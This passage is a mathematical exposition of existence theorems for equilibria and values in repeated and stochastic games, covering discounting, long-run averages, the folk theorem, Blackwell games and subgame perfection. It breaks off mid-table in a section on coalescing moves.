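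Glicksberg looks for a fixed point of the map that takes each combination of mixed strategies to the players' best replies to it. Such a fixed point is an equilibrium, because each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. Shizuo Kakutani had shown in 1941 that a fixed point exists in finitely many dimensions if the set of strategies is compact and convex, the sets of best replies are non-empty and convex, and limits of best replies are also best replies. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Mixed strategies over infinitely many plans need infinitely many dimensions, so Glicksberg approximates the set of strategies, within a small tolerance, by one with finitely many dimensions and applies Kakutani's theorem there. Because the original set is compact, the approximate fixed points accumulate around an exact one as the tolerance shrinks.

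The proof uses mixtures of plans because a player's best replies form a convex set among mixed strategies, but not always among behaviour strategies. Suppose a player gets 1 for showing the same side of a coin in two rounds, and 0 otherwise. "Always heads" and "always tails" are both best replies, and so is any mixture of the two. But averaging the two plans history by history gives a fair toss in each round, which succeeds only half the time. We therefore find an equilibrium in the normal form first, then use Kuhn's theorem to convert it to behaviour strategies.

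In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are optimal, so the existence of an equilibrium implies the minimax theorem, as Glicksberg notes. We can also prove that a discounted game has a value without using a fixed-point theorem. If we count only the discounted payoffs of the first n rounds, we get a finite game with some value v. If player 1 plays optimally in this game and arbitrarily afterwards, player 1 gets at least v plus d^n times the lowest stage payoff. Similarly, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most v plus d^n times the highest stage payoff. These bounds differ by d^n × M, where M is the highest stage payoff minus the lowest. The difference shrinks to zero as n grows, so the most player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1.

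In both finite and discounted repeated games, which Sorin's 1992 survey treats together, the sets of Nash and subgame perfect equilibrium payoffs are non-empty and compact. Because the sets are compact, each player has a best and a worst equilibrium of each kind, rather than a series of equilibria that only approach a best or worst payoff. A player's worst subgame perfect equilibrium is the harshest punishment with which the others can credibly threaten that player.

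Glicksberg's theorem does not itself produce a subgame perfect equilibrium, for the same reason as in the finite case. According to He and Sun, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the existence result for games without a last round under continuity at infinity, meaning that events in the distant future have a negligible effect on payoffs. Discounting guarantees this condition.

We can prove the result by stopping the game after n rounds. The shortened game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Suppose the players follow it in the infinite game and do anything they like after round n. Measured in payoffs from a history of k rounds onwards, a player who deviates after that history gains nothing up to round n and at most d^(n−k) × M afterwards. A behaviour strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action after each history. The thinning argument works for such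 lists too, so some subsequence of the equilibria converges as n grows. In the limit, no player can gain by deviating after any history.

This construction may find only some of the equilibria. In the shortened prisoner's dilemma, both players always defect, so the limit is permanent defection, however patient they are. Cooperation reappears if we allow ε-equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Suppose two players with d = 0.9 play 36 rounds and both use *Anyone*, the plan that cooperates until anyone has defected. The most either player can gain by deviating is about 0.0025, by defecting in the last round for one extra unit with weight 0.1 × 0.9^35. *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that the subgame perfect equilibria of infinite games are limits of subgame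 perfect ε-equilibria of such shortened games, as the horizon grows and ε shrinks.

### A value needs less continuity than an equilibrium

Suppose two players repeat matching pennies with discounting, and player 1 also pays player 2 an undiscounted fine of 1 for showing tails before player 2 ever has. If player 2 always shows heads, player 1 pays the fine under every plan of the form "heads for n rounds, then tails". As n grows, these plans converge to "always heads", under which there is no fine. The payoff is therefore discontinuous, so Glicksberg's theorem doesn't apply.

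The game still has a value, by a theorem Mertens proves in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions* (1983). The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with compact strategy sets and payoffs bounded from above or from below. It requires only that each player's payoff be upper semicontinuous in that player's own strategy when the opponent's is fixed, not that payoffs be jointly continuous. As a player's strategies converge, that player's payoff may therefore jump up at the limit but not down.

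In the game with the fine, player 1's payoff jumps up when the late switch to tails disappears, and the condition allows this upward jump. Changes in player 2's plan cause no jump. If nobody shows tails under the current plans, a change to player 2's plan that affects only distant rounds can only make player 2 the first to show tails, and then player 1 owes nothing.

Mertens also proves that each player can come within any ε > 0 of the value by mixing only finitely many plans. He wants this result because a player can carry out a finite mixture by tossing coins, and because its expected payoff stays well defined even against an opponent who randomises in an unusual way, as in the finitely additive version of Wald's game. The compactness assumption has to hold for both players. He cites an example of Kuhn's in which the theorem fails because only one player satisfies the assumption.

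Continuity is hardly needed if we ask only for a value and not for optimal strategies. David Blackwell began in 1969 to study repeated zero-sum games in which the payoff can depend on the whole infinite play in almost any way (Flesch and Solan, 2022, *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*). In 1998 Donald Martin proved that such a game has a value whenever the stage game has finitely many actions and the payoff is bounded and Borel-measurable, a condition that practically every explicitly described payoff meets. For games that are not zero-sum, the corresponding question is whether an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0. In 2022 Flesch and Solan called this question "challenging and largely uncharted", with answers only for special classes of games.

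In *Value and Equilibrium*, Sorin (2022) argues that neither concept should count as an extension or a special case of the other. A value concerns what each player can guarantee alone, and the usual existence proofs rest on separating convex sets. An equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the others', so the standard existence theorem assumes joint continuity and its proof uses a fixed point.

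A one-shot game by Aumann and Maschler, which Sorin discusses and which is retold here with coins, shows the difference. Player 1 gets 2 if both players show heads, 1 if both show tails, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets 1 if the sides differ and 0 if they match. In the only equilibrium, player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/3, and player 1 expects 2/3. Player 1 could guarantee that same 2/3 by showing heads with probability 1/3, but the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 1/2, because player 2 might always show tails. So proving that an equilibrium exists does not prove that its strategies guarantee the players their equilibrium payoffs, whereas optimal strategies in a zero-sum game do guarantee the value.

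### Where the conversion is needed

For an ordinary repeated game, we don't need this proof if we only want existence. Repeating a solution of the stage game in every round gives an equilibrium, even a subgame perfect one, and in the zero-sum case it gives the value. The longer proof mainly adds that the set of equilibrium payoffs is compact.

However, the shortcut works only because each round can be solved separately. The existence proof needs only finitely many histories of each length and payoffs that barely depend on the distant future. Many games have these properties even though their rounds are closely linked.

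Payoffs may not be sums over rounds, for example. Take player 1's payoffs from the Aumann–Maschler game as points: 2 for two heads, 1 for two tails and 0 otherwise. Two players play two rounds, and player 1 wins the match with at least 2 points in total. After two heads in round one, player 1 has already won. After two tails, any match in round two is enough, and player 1 can get one with probability 1/2. With no points, player 1 would need two heads, which player 2 prevents by showing tails. Round one therefore amounts to this game, whose entries are player 1's chances of winning the match:

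| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | 0 | 1/2 |

The game's value is 1/3. The best way to collect points in a single round is to show heads with probability 1/3, but if player 1 does this in both rounds, it guarantees only 2/9, because player 2 can show tails first and then show heads if player 1 has a point and tails if not. Player 1 should instead make the second-round choice depend on the score.

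We could work backwards in a game with only two rounds, but the existence proof also covers continuous payoffs of this kind in games without a last round. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) proves existence for continuous payoffs in general by approximating them with games that end after finitely many moves. In *The Modified Stochastic Games*, Solan (2017) considers players whose expected discounted payoff counts only up to a cut-off. He gets an equilibrium by what he calls standard arguments. The set of plans is compact, so the set of mixed strategies is too, and the capped payoff is continuous and concave in each player's own strategy. Concavity keeps the sets of best replies convex, even though the cap means that a mixture's payoff is no longer the average of its plans' payoffs.

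The players' actions may also change the game itself. Suppose two fishing fleets play the prisoner's dilemma until the first round in which both defect. The stock then collapses, and each fleet gets −1 in every later round. If both always defect, each gets

(1−d) × 1 − d = 1 − 2d

which is −0.8 when d = 0.9. A fleet that always cooperates instead gets 0, because the stock survives. So repeating the stage equilibrium is not an equilibrium here when d is above 1/2, although defecting still gains a unit in the current round. The existence proof applies without any change. In one equilibrium, one fleet always defects and the other always cooperates to prevent the collapse, with payoffs of 4 and 0.

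Games with a changing state are called stochastic games, since chance may also influence the next state. Solan reports that Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 and proved that the discounted zero-sum version has a value. Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that equilibria exist for several players. All these results use stationary strategies, in which a player's action depends only on the current state and not on the rest of the history. They therefore prove more than the conversion to a one-shot game does, since a table of plans gives no reason to expect that such simple strategies are enough.

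The table is even less helpful when the state can take uncountably many values, as a price or a stock of capital can. Mertens and Parthasarathy, in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, prove that subgame perfect equilibria exist in such games by working with sets of possible equilibrium payoffs instead of the table. They start with a set large enough to contain every feasible payoff and repeatedly discard those that no equilibrium of the current round can support. If players also have infinitely many actions, the proof needs a strong assumption about how smoothly the probabilities of tomorrow's states depend on today's actions. This assumption excludes many economic models in which actions determine the next state exactly.

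Private information links rounds in another way, since a player who uses it may give it away. In an example of Renault's, a fair coin selects one of two tables, and only player 1 learns which. These are player 1's payoffs in a zero-sum game:

| | Table a: left | Table a: right | Table b: left | Table b: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The players use the same table in every round and see each other's actions, but player 2 does not see the payoffs. In a single round, player 1 should choose top in table a and bottom in table b, for an expected payoff of 1/2. Doing this in the first of two rounds reveals the table, and player 2 can then hold player 1 to 0 in the second, for an average of 1/4. Player 1 does better by tossing a fair coin to choose between top and bottom in round one, which yields 1/4 and reveals nothing, and then using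 the information in round two, which yields 1/2. The average is then 3/8. Renault shows that in a very long game player 1 can do no better than ignore the information, and the value is 1/4.

The conversion is useful here because player 1's plan can assign an action to every combination of table and history. The draw of the table is a chance move before round one. With finitely many rounds, this is an ordinary finite game, so the minimax theorem applies even though the players have different information.

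### Existence without a method

None of these proofs gives a method for finding the equilibrium. The thinning argument keeps an action that infinitely many plans choose, but we can't identify that action by inspecting finitely many plans in the sequence. Kakutani's theorem establishes that a fixed point exists but doesn't locate it. Working backwards doesn't help either, since a discounted game has no last round to start from and so, as Sorin points out, induction is not available.

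We could settle for an approximation and stop the game early. If the players follow an equilibrium of the first n rounds, nobody can gain more than d^n × M by deviating in the infinite game. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs range from 0 to 4, so M = 4. With d = 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.1, we need

4 × 0.9^n ≤ 0.1

The left-hand side is just above 0.1 at n = 35 and about 0.09 at n = 36, so 36 rounds suffice. With more patient players (d = 0.99), it takes 368 rounds.

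The same cut-off works for values. Sorin (2021) notes in *Dynamics in Games* that the values of two zero-sum games with the same strategies differ by at most the largest difference between their payoffs. Replacing everything after round 36 with a constant payoff in the same range therefore changes the value by less than 0.1.

This turns an infinite problem into a finite one, but not into one that we could solve from the table. In 36 rounds of a game with two players and two actions each, a player has

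2^((4^36 − 1)/3)

plans, a number with about 4.7 × 10^20 digits. Merging equivalent plans leaves 2^(2^36 − 1), which still has about 21 billion digits. For the prisoner's dilemma we can find equilibria by reasoning about the game, as with *Anyone*. For a game without such an obvious solution, the existence proof assures us that there is something to look for, in a table that nobody could write down.

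## Long-run average payoffs, where the proof fails

The existence proof for discounted games relies on distant rounds having little effect on payoffs. If players care about their long-run average payoff, only distant rounds have any effect, so the proof fails.

### A jump at the limit

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma use the plan "cooperate for n rounds, then defect for ever", each gets a long-run average of 1, however large n is. As n grows, the plans converge to "always cooperate", because any given history eventually falls within the cooperative stretch. But two players who always cooperate get 3 each, so the payoff jumps from 1 to 3 at the limit. With discount factor d there is no jump, since the same plans yield 3 − 2d^n, which approaches 3.

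The set of plans is still compact, because the thinning argument requires only that there be finitely many actions, whatever the payoffs. But the payoffs are no longer continuous in the plans. The proof of Glicksberg's theorem uses continuity to ensure that every player has a best reply and that limits of best replies are also best replies.

Under the long-run average, a player may have no best reply. Suppose player 2 cooperates until player 1 first defects. If that happens in round n, player 2 defects in every later round whose number is a multiple of n and cooperates in the others. By defecting from round n onwards, player 1 gets 4 − 3/n, which is 2.5 for n = 2, 3.7 for n = 10 and 3.97 for n = 100. Starting later always gives player 1 more, but never defecting gives only 3.

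An ordinary repeated game still has an equilibrium under the long-run average, since the players can play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. For other payoffs that depend on the long run, the proof fails and an equilibrium may not exist. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, give an example with a single player, who chooses 0 or 1 in each round. The payoff is the long-run frequency of 1s, except that a frequency of exactly 1 gives a payoff of 0. The player can get a payoff arbitrarily close to 1 but never 1 itself, so no plan is optimal. This is why most results in this area concern ε-equilibria.

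### Choosing a definition

Some plays have average payoffs that never converge, so their cells in the normal form are empty. To fill them, we must choose how to assign payoffs to those plays, and that choice can change the game.

Suppose that in matching pennies the two coins match in round 1, differ in the next 9 rounds, match in the next 90, and so on. Player 1's average payoff then keeps swinging between about −0.82 and 0.82, and player 2's average is always the negative of player 1's. If each player's payoff is the lower limit of that player's averages, both get about −0.82, and the game is no longer zero-sum. We could keep it zero-sum by using the lower limit for player 1 and the upper limit for player 2, but that favours player 2.

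When players randomise, the payoff can depend on whether we take the expectation or the limit first. Suppose player 2 always shows heads, and player 1 tosses a fair coin before the game to decide whether to produce these blocks or their mirror image, with matches and mismatches exchanged. Player 1's expected average is 0 after any number of rounds, so taking the expectation first gives 0. Taking the lower limit of each play first gives −0.82.

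Sorin defines three kinds of equilibrium for the infinite game. In all of them, the players' expected averages converge if everyone follows the plans.

- In a lower equilibrium, no deviation gives a player averages whose lower limit exceeds the equilibrium payoff.
- An upper equilibrium applies the same test to the upper limit, which is stricter. If the equilibrium payoff is 2, a deviation whose averages swing between 1.18 and 2.82 passes as unprofitable under the lower limit but not under the upper.
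- In a uniform equilibrium, for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that nobody can gain more than ε by deviating in any game of at least N rounds.

Two players who both use *Anyone* are in a uniform equilibrium, because the best deviation in a game of T rounds is to defect in the last round, which raises the deviator's average payoff by only 1/T.

The uniform definition makes the infinite game a model of long finite ones. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, recall that Aumann and Maschler defended the long-run average on these grounds. Players may not know when the game will end, or may find it too much trouble to take the end into account, so they need a rule of thumb that works in any long game.

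*Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) applies a similar idea to discounting. It studies plans that remain in subgame perfect equilibrium at every discount factor close enough to 1. *Anyone* qualifies, because it works for every d of at least 1/3. Plans that randomise rarely qualify, because a player can be indifferent between two actions over a whole range of discount factors only if both yield the same expected payoff in the current round, and many of the usual punishments don't meet this condition. The paper proves a folk theorem, of the kind described below, for payoffs that players can sustain under this restriction.

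### Kuhn's number-and-function game

Existence proofs can also fail when strategy sets are not compact, even if payoffs are continuous. Mertens reports an example from Kuhn's unpublished lecture notes. Player 1 picks a number x between 0 and 1. Player 2 picks a continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself whose integral is 1/2, and pays player 1 the amount f(x).

Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by drawing x uniformly, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 with the constant function 1/2. So the game has a value if player 1 may draw from a continuum. But if player 1 randomizes over only finitely many numbers, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, player 2 can choose a function that drops to zero at those points and is slightly above 1/2 elsewhere. Player 2 can hold the payoff to zero in the same way against any finite set of numbers.

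Player 2's set of choices is not compact, although player 1's is. For example, player 2's options include functions that drop to zero at 0.5 in an ever narrower dip. These functions approach 1/2 everywhere except at 0.5, where they stay at zero, so their limit is discontinuous and is not one of player 2's options. Mertens notes that the payoff here is jointly continuous, so the lack of compactness is enough to make his theorem on finite mixtures fail.

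Compactness is a problem in a repeated game only when players can choose from infinitely many actions in a round.

### The folk theorem

For ordinary repeated games with long-run average payoffs, we can construct equilibria directly, without the normal form. By the folk theorem, the Nash equilibrium payoffs are exactly the averages of stage-game payoffs that give every player at least their minimax level.

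The construction starts from a target play with the desired averages. If the players are to average 3.5 and 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, they can alternate between CC and DC. For averages that no cycle produces exactly, they can play longer and longer blocks of cycles whose averages approach the target. Everyone follows the target play as long as everyone else does. If a player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax level for ever. The departure may raise the player's payoff in one round, but a single round does not affect the long-run average, and afterwards the player averages at most the minimax level.

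Sorin stresses that the target must be a definite play rather than a random one, so that everyone sees a departure when it happens.

Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax level, because the player could switch to a best reply in each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium payoffs therefore fill the region with corners (1, 1), (11/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 11/3). At (11/3, 1), the players play DC twice for each CC. Player 2 accepts this because the punishment for deviating would be no better.

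Permanent punishment may hurt the punishers too. In 1976 Aumann and Shapley, and independently Rubinstein, proved that subgame perfect equilibria yield the same set of payoffs as Nash equilibria. The players punish only long enough to cancel the gain from deviating. Since this takes finitely many rounds, punishing doesn't lower their long-run average payoffs.

So we get many equilibria without a fixed-point theorem, and the construction is explicit enough to turn into an algorithm. It also uses the discontinuity, as Sorin's three-player example shows. Players 1 and 2 each show a side of a coin. Player 1 gets 1 if the sides match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and player 3, who makes no choices, gets 1 if both show tails. With discounting, however patient the players are, players 1 and 2 must each toss a fair coin in every round, because the other would exploit anything predictable, and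 the payoffs are (1/2, 1/2, 1/4).

With long-run averages, players 1 and 2 can alternate between both showing tails and showing different sides, for payoffs of (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Player 2 could win a round by showing heads when tails is due, but one round doesn't affect the long-run average, and player 1 would respond by tossing a fair coin from then on. So player 3's payoff depends on whether the other two are extremely patient or care only about the long run. Sorin shows that with two players, the discounted equilibrium payoffs do approach the folk theorem's set as d approaches 1.

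### Winning sets and Blackwell games

The folk theorem applies to averages of stage payoffs. The theory of payoffs that depend on the whole play in other ways developed from games in which a player either wins or loses.

In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart studied games in which two players take turns forever and player 1 wins if the play belongs to a given set. They proved that one of the players has a winning plan if the set is open or closed. The set is open if every win for player 1 is certain after finitely many moves. Flesch and Solan report that Martin extended this result to all Borel sets in 1975, and that without the Borel condition it is possible that neither player has a winning plan.

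In 1969 Blackwell proved that a game with simultaneous moves has a value if the winning set is a countable intersection of open sets. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies forever, and player 1 wins if the coins match infinitely often. For each k, the plays with at least k matches form an open set, and player 1 wins if the play is in all of these sets. The value is 1, because player 1 can toss a fair coin in every round, and the coins then match infinitely often with probability 1. No finite part of the play determines who wins, so the payoff is far from continuous.

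Lower and upper limits of averages are bounded Borel payoffs, so zero-sum games with these payoffs also have a value by Martin's 1998 theorem. Martin proved it by reducing games with simultaneous moves to games in which the players take turns.

### Payoffs that depend only on the long run

Finding an equilibrium for several players is harder than finding a value. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues solved the problem for tail-measurable payoffs, which do not change if we alter finitely many rounds of a play. Upper and lower limits of averages are tail-measurable, but discounted sums are not.

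With finitely many players, the proof attaches a number d_i(h) to every history h for each player i. After any history, these numbers define a small auxiliary game, in which the players choose actions once and player i gets the number attached to the extended history. An extension of Martin's work shows that we can choose the numbers so that

1. player i's minimax level in each auxiliary game is at least what it is in the rest of the repeated game, less a small error, and
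2. if player i gets at least this level in every auxiliary game, then player i also expects at least this much in the repeated game, from any history onwards.

The auxiliary games are finite, so each has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and in an equilibrium nobody gets less than their minimax level. If the players use these equilibria after every history, each expects at least their minimax level minus ε, whatever has happened so far. This argument still uses Nash's theorem, but applies it to one round at a time instead of to the table of plans.

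The rest of the argument resembles the folk theorem. Because early rounds do not affect payoffs, a player's minimax level is the same after every history. As the play unfolds, a player's expected payoff converges to the actual payoff with probability one. The expected payoff never falls below the minimax level minus ε, so the actual payoff doesn't either. At least one definite play must therefore give every player at least that much. The players follow that play and punish anyone who departs from it.

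The theorem holds even with a countably infinite number of players, although one-shot games with that many players can lack an equilibrium. In an example by Mark Voorneveld, players numbered 0, 1, 2, … each choose 0 or 1 and want to be in the minority. Whether the 1s are in the minority doesn't depend on any finite group of players, so it is either certain or impossible in advance. Either way, everyone would choose the same side, which then could not be the minority.

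In the repeated version, a player wins by being in the minority in all but finitely many rounds. Let player i choose 0 in the first i rounds and 1 from then on. In each round only finitely many players choose 1, so those players are in the minority. Each player chooses 1 in all but finitely many rounds, so everyone wins.

Flesch and Solan also describe an equilibrium in which the players keep randomising, which makes a deviation harder to detect. They use a 2022 result by Alon and colleagues. Suppose n players are meant to reach some goal with probability above 1 − δ, and one of them deviates. If they miss the goal, an observer can try to identify the deviator from the play, and the probability that they miss it and the observer blames someone else is below 2√((n−1)δ).

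A simpler argument works for some games in which each player either wins or loses. *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* covers n players whose minimax probabilities of winning add up to more than n − 1, such as three players with 0.7 each. In this example, an equilibrium of a suitable finite approximation of the game gives each player at most about a 0.3 chance of losing. These chances add up to less than 1, so all three win in some plays, and a compactness argument extends this to the infinite game.

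### General payoffs in 2025 and 2026

No one yet knows whether games with several players and bounded Borel payoffs always have ε-equilibria, a question *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) also raises, but there has been progress on special cases. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite one such result, a 2025 folk theorem for tail-measurable payoffs, and study zero-sum games in which only player 1 knows which of several payoff functions applies. Aumann and Maschler proved that such games have a value when payoffs are long-run averages, but they may not have one with other tail-measurable payoffs. The amount player 1 can guarantee is still simple to describe, because player 1 needs to reveal information only once, at the start.

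*Games with infinite past* (2025) removes the first round instead of the last. The conversion to a one-shot game then fails at an earlier step, because plans no longer determine a play. Two players who have always used tit-for-tat may have cooperated for ever or defected for ever. An equilibrium therefore has to specify the play as well as the plans. In two-player games with one winner and one loser, an equilibrium exists if the winning set is a countable union of closed sets or a countable intersection of open sets. It may not exist for sets one level higher in the Borel hierarchy.

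The theorem of Khan and colleagues on finitely additive randomisation also covers long-run averages. In the example without a best reply, player 1 could get a payoff of 4 by randomising the first round of defection so that it comes after any given round with probability one. I find it hard to see how anyone could follow such a plan, because player 1 would be certain to defect eventually but also certain not to have defected by any given round.

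Whitmeyer (2026), in *There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium*, identifies another drawback by letting players in matching pennies name a whole number instead of showing a side of the coin. Naming n earns a player n/(2(n+1)) from an opponent who shows a side. If both players name numbers, the one with the larger number receives the difference between the two corresponding amounts. Every number is strictly worse than the next one, so no sensible player should name any of them. But if both players ignore the numbers, each would gain by naming 1, which earns 1/4 for certain. Whitmeyer proves that no solution concept can cover all bounded games, meet a minimal consistency condition for zero-sum games, and always exclude the whole set of such inferior actions. A finitely additive equilibrium can give each inferior action probability zero and still give the set of them probability one.

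### When actions change the state

Stochastic games are harder to analyse under long-run averages because, as in the fishing example, repeating a stage equilibrium is not a safe fallback. According to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), for games with finitely many states and actions, Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that two-player zero-sum games have a uniform value, and Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that two-player games in general have uniform equilibrium payoffs.

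With three or more players the question was still open in November 2026. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) calls it one of the main open problems in game theory and solves another special case. In 1999 Solan settled the three-player case for absorbing games, in which play can leave only one state. For stopping games, where the players decide when to end the game, *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that ε-equilibria exist for three players, and for any number if, roughly speaking, fresh continuous randomness keeps arriving. Without that condition, the four-player case is open. If the game has a last round, working backwards from it settles all of these cases.

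### Values that do not converge

In zero-sum stochastic games with finitely many states and actions, we can avoid the infinite game by taking the value at each discount factor d and letting d approach 1, provided the players can see the state. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, constructed a game with seven hidden states in which both players see all actions and payoffs and receive the same signals. Every discounted version of this game has a value, but the values don't converge as d approaches 1.

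An equivalent game has two rooms. Player 1 gets 0 per round in the low room and 1 per round in the high room, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 gets. Player 1 decides when to try to leave the low room, and player 2 decides when to try to leave the high one. In each round of waiting, a public coin toss either adds one to the current run of heads or resets it to zero. An attempt to leave after n heads in a row fails with probability 2^(−n). If it fails, play stays in that room forever. A lower risk requires a longer wait, since the expected time to get n heads in a row grows like 2^n.

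The one difference between the players is that Player 2's risk falls only at even numbers of heads, so it is no lower after five heads than after four.

For patient players, the ideal risk is about √(2(1−d)). Taking c times the ideal risk imposes a loss proportional to c + 1/c. This sum is 2 at the ideal risk and 2.5 at half or double it. If the game starts in the high room, its value is close to player 2's loss divided by the sum of the two players' losses.

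| 1 − d | Ideal risk | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss | Limit of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32, 1/512, … | 1/4, 1/16, … | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1/128, 1/2048, … | 1/8, 1/32, … | 2 | 2.5 | 5/9 |

In the second row, the ideal risk requires an odd number of heads, so player 2 has to settle for half or double that risk. As d approaches 1, the game's value keeps moving back and forth between about 1/2 and about 5/9, so knowing that the players are very patient is not enough to determine it.

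Ziliotto's example refuted two conjectures that Mertens published in 1987. One was that the values of discounted and T-round games always converge to a common limit. The other was that a player who knows everything the opponent knows can guarantee that limit in long games. In a variant of the example, the values of the T-round games do not converge either.

Convergence holds under stronger assumptions about the hidden state. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) proves that a uniform value exists if, roughly, the state keeps mixing whatever the players do. Ziliotto's game violates this condition because, after a failed attempt to leave a room, play stays there forever.

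## Whether the one-shot game keeps everything that matters

The conversion preserves every Nash equilibrium, because equilibrium depends only on the table of plans and payoffs. Subgame perfection is harder to recover, because the table doesn't show the histories of play. Game theorists disagree about whether that is a real loss.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

We can add a third action, P for "punish", to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who plays P gets −2 whatever the other player does, and the other player gets −1 unless they also play P.

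| | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | −1, −2 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **P** | −2, −1 | −2, −1 | −2, −2 |

DD is still the only equilibrium of the stage game, even if players randomise. P yields less than D against every action, so nobody uses it, and without P the game is the old prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the players play twice, add up their payoffs, and both use the plan *Threat*, which is to cooperate in round one, then in round two defect if the other player cooperated and play P otherwise. They cooperate in round one and defect in round two, for 3 + 1 = 4 each. A player who defects in round one instead gets 4, but then faces P and gets at most −1, so at most 3 in total. Opening with P is worse, and in round two the best reply to a defector is to defect. So both playing *Threat* is a Nash equilibrium.

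A threat is credible if the player would want to carry it out when the time came. This threat is not credible, because if player 1 defects in round one, *Threat* requires player 2 to play P and get −2, when player 2 could get 1 by defecting against a defector. Subgame perfection requires both players to defect in round two after every history. Working backwards as before, they also defect in round one, so the only subgame perfect outcome is defection in both rounds, for a total of 2 each.

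### Rejecting the threat from the table

Compare *Threat* with two other plans. *No threat* cooperates and then defects whatever happened, and *Always defect* is what its name suggests.

| | Threat | No threat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **No threat** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 3, −2 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

One plan weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. *No threat* weakly dominates *Threat* because the two do equally well against anyone who opens with cooperation, and *No threat* does better by at least one unit against anyone else. We can see this from the payoffs without looking at the tree.

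Player 2's choice of *Threat* does not deter player 1, even if an umpire would carry out the punishment, because the players hand in their plans secretly. Player 1 is deterred by expecting *Threat*, and player 2 can hand in *No threat* without changing that expectation.

The same test works on the whole table. Each player has 3 × 3^3 = 81 reduced plans. Any plan that plays C or P in round two, after a first round it allows, is weakly dominated by the otherwise identical plan that defects there. Deleting these dominated plans leaves three, which open with C, D or P and then defect. They form the stage game with one unit added to every payoff, where *Always defect* dominates the other two. Deleting dominated plans twice therefore leads to the subgame perfect outcome.

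Deleting dominated plans is not a reliable method in general, as Hillas and Kohlberg (2002), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, show with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Top dominates both other rows. If we delete Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right and the outcome is (2, 0). If we delete Middle first, Right weakly dominates Left and the outcome is (1, 0). Hillas and Kohlberg trace this dependence on order to two conflicting ideas. A player who avoids weakly dominated strategies uses the opponent's unlikely moves to break ties, but a theorist who deletes those moves treats them as irrelevant. Deleting all dominated strategies at once in each pass, as we did with the 81 plans, makes order irrelevant, but here it leaves both outcomes.

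In another of their games, the deletion never starts. Player 1 can stop, with payoffs (5, 4), or go on to a simultaneous game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

Player 1 gets at least 6 in every equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so stopping for 5 is not subgame perfect. But stopping is still part of a Nash equilibrium in which player 2 would toss a coin between left and centre, since going on would then give player 1 at most 4. No plan dominates another, so deleting dominated plans cannot remove this equilibrium. Deleting dominated randomised strategies as well does remove it, because right gives player 2 as much as the coin toss against stopping or down, and more against up.

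### Different trees with the same table

Anyone who works from the table has to treat trees with the same table alike. The reduced table merges all plans that give every player the same payoffs. Thompson's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952) shows that two finite trees without chance moves have the same reduced table exactly when we can turn one into the other using only four kinds of change.

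1. **Interchanging moves.** If the second player to move cannot see the first player's move, we can draw them in either order, as in a round of the prisoner's dilemma.
2. **Coalescing moves.** A player first chooses between stopping and going on, and then immediately between up and down. We can replace this with a single choice among stop, up and down.
3. **Adding a superfluous move.** Before round two, player 1 presses one of two buttons that do nothing and that nobody else sees. The tree gets more branches, but the payoffs stay the same.
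4. **Inflation and deflation.** We can split an information set, or merge two, if the player's own earlier moves are all that separate the positions. The player who forgets their first action in the two-round prisoner's dilemma has the same eight-by-eight table as one who remembers it.

Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, object to the fourth change, inflation and deflation, because it alters the strategic features of a game. For example, the forgetful player cannot randomise during play as freely as one with perfect recall. They prove that this change is unnecessary if the players have perfect recall, because two of the other three changes and a modified version of the third are enough to reduce any finite tree to its table.

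Coalescing looks harmless, but it can change which equilibria are subgame perfect. Consider this table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
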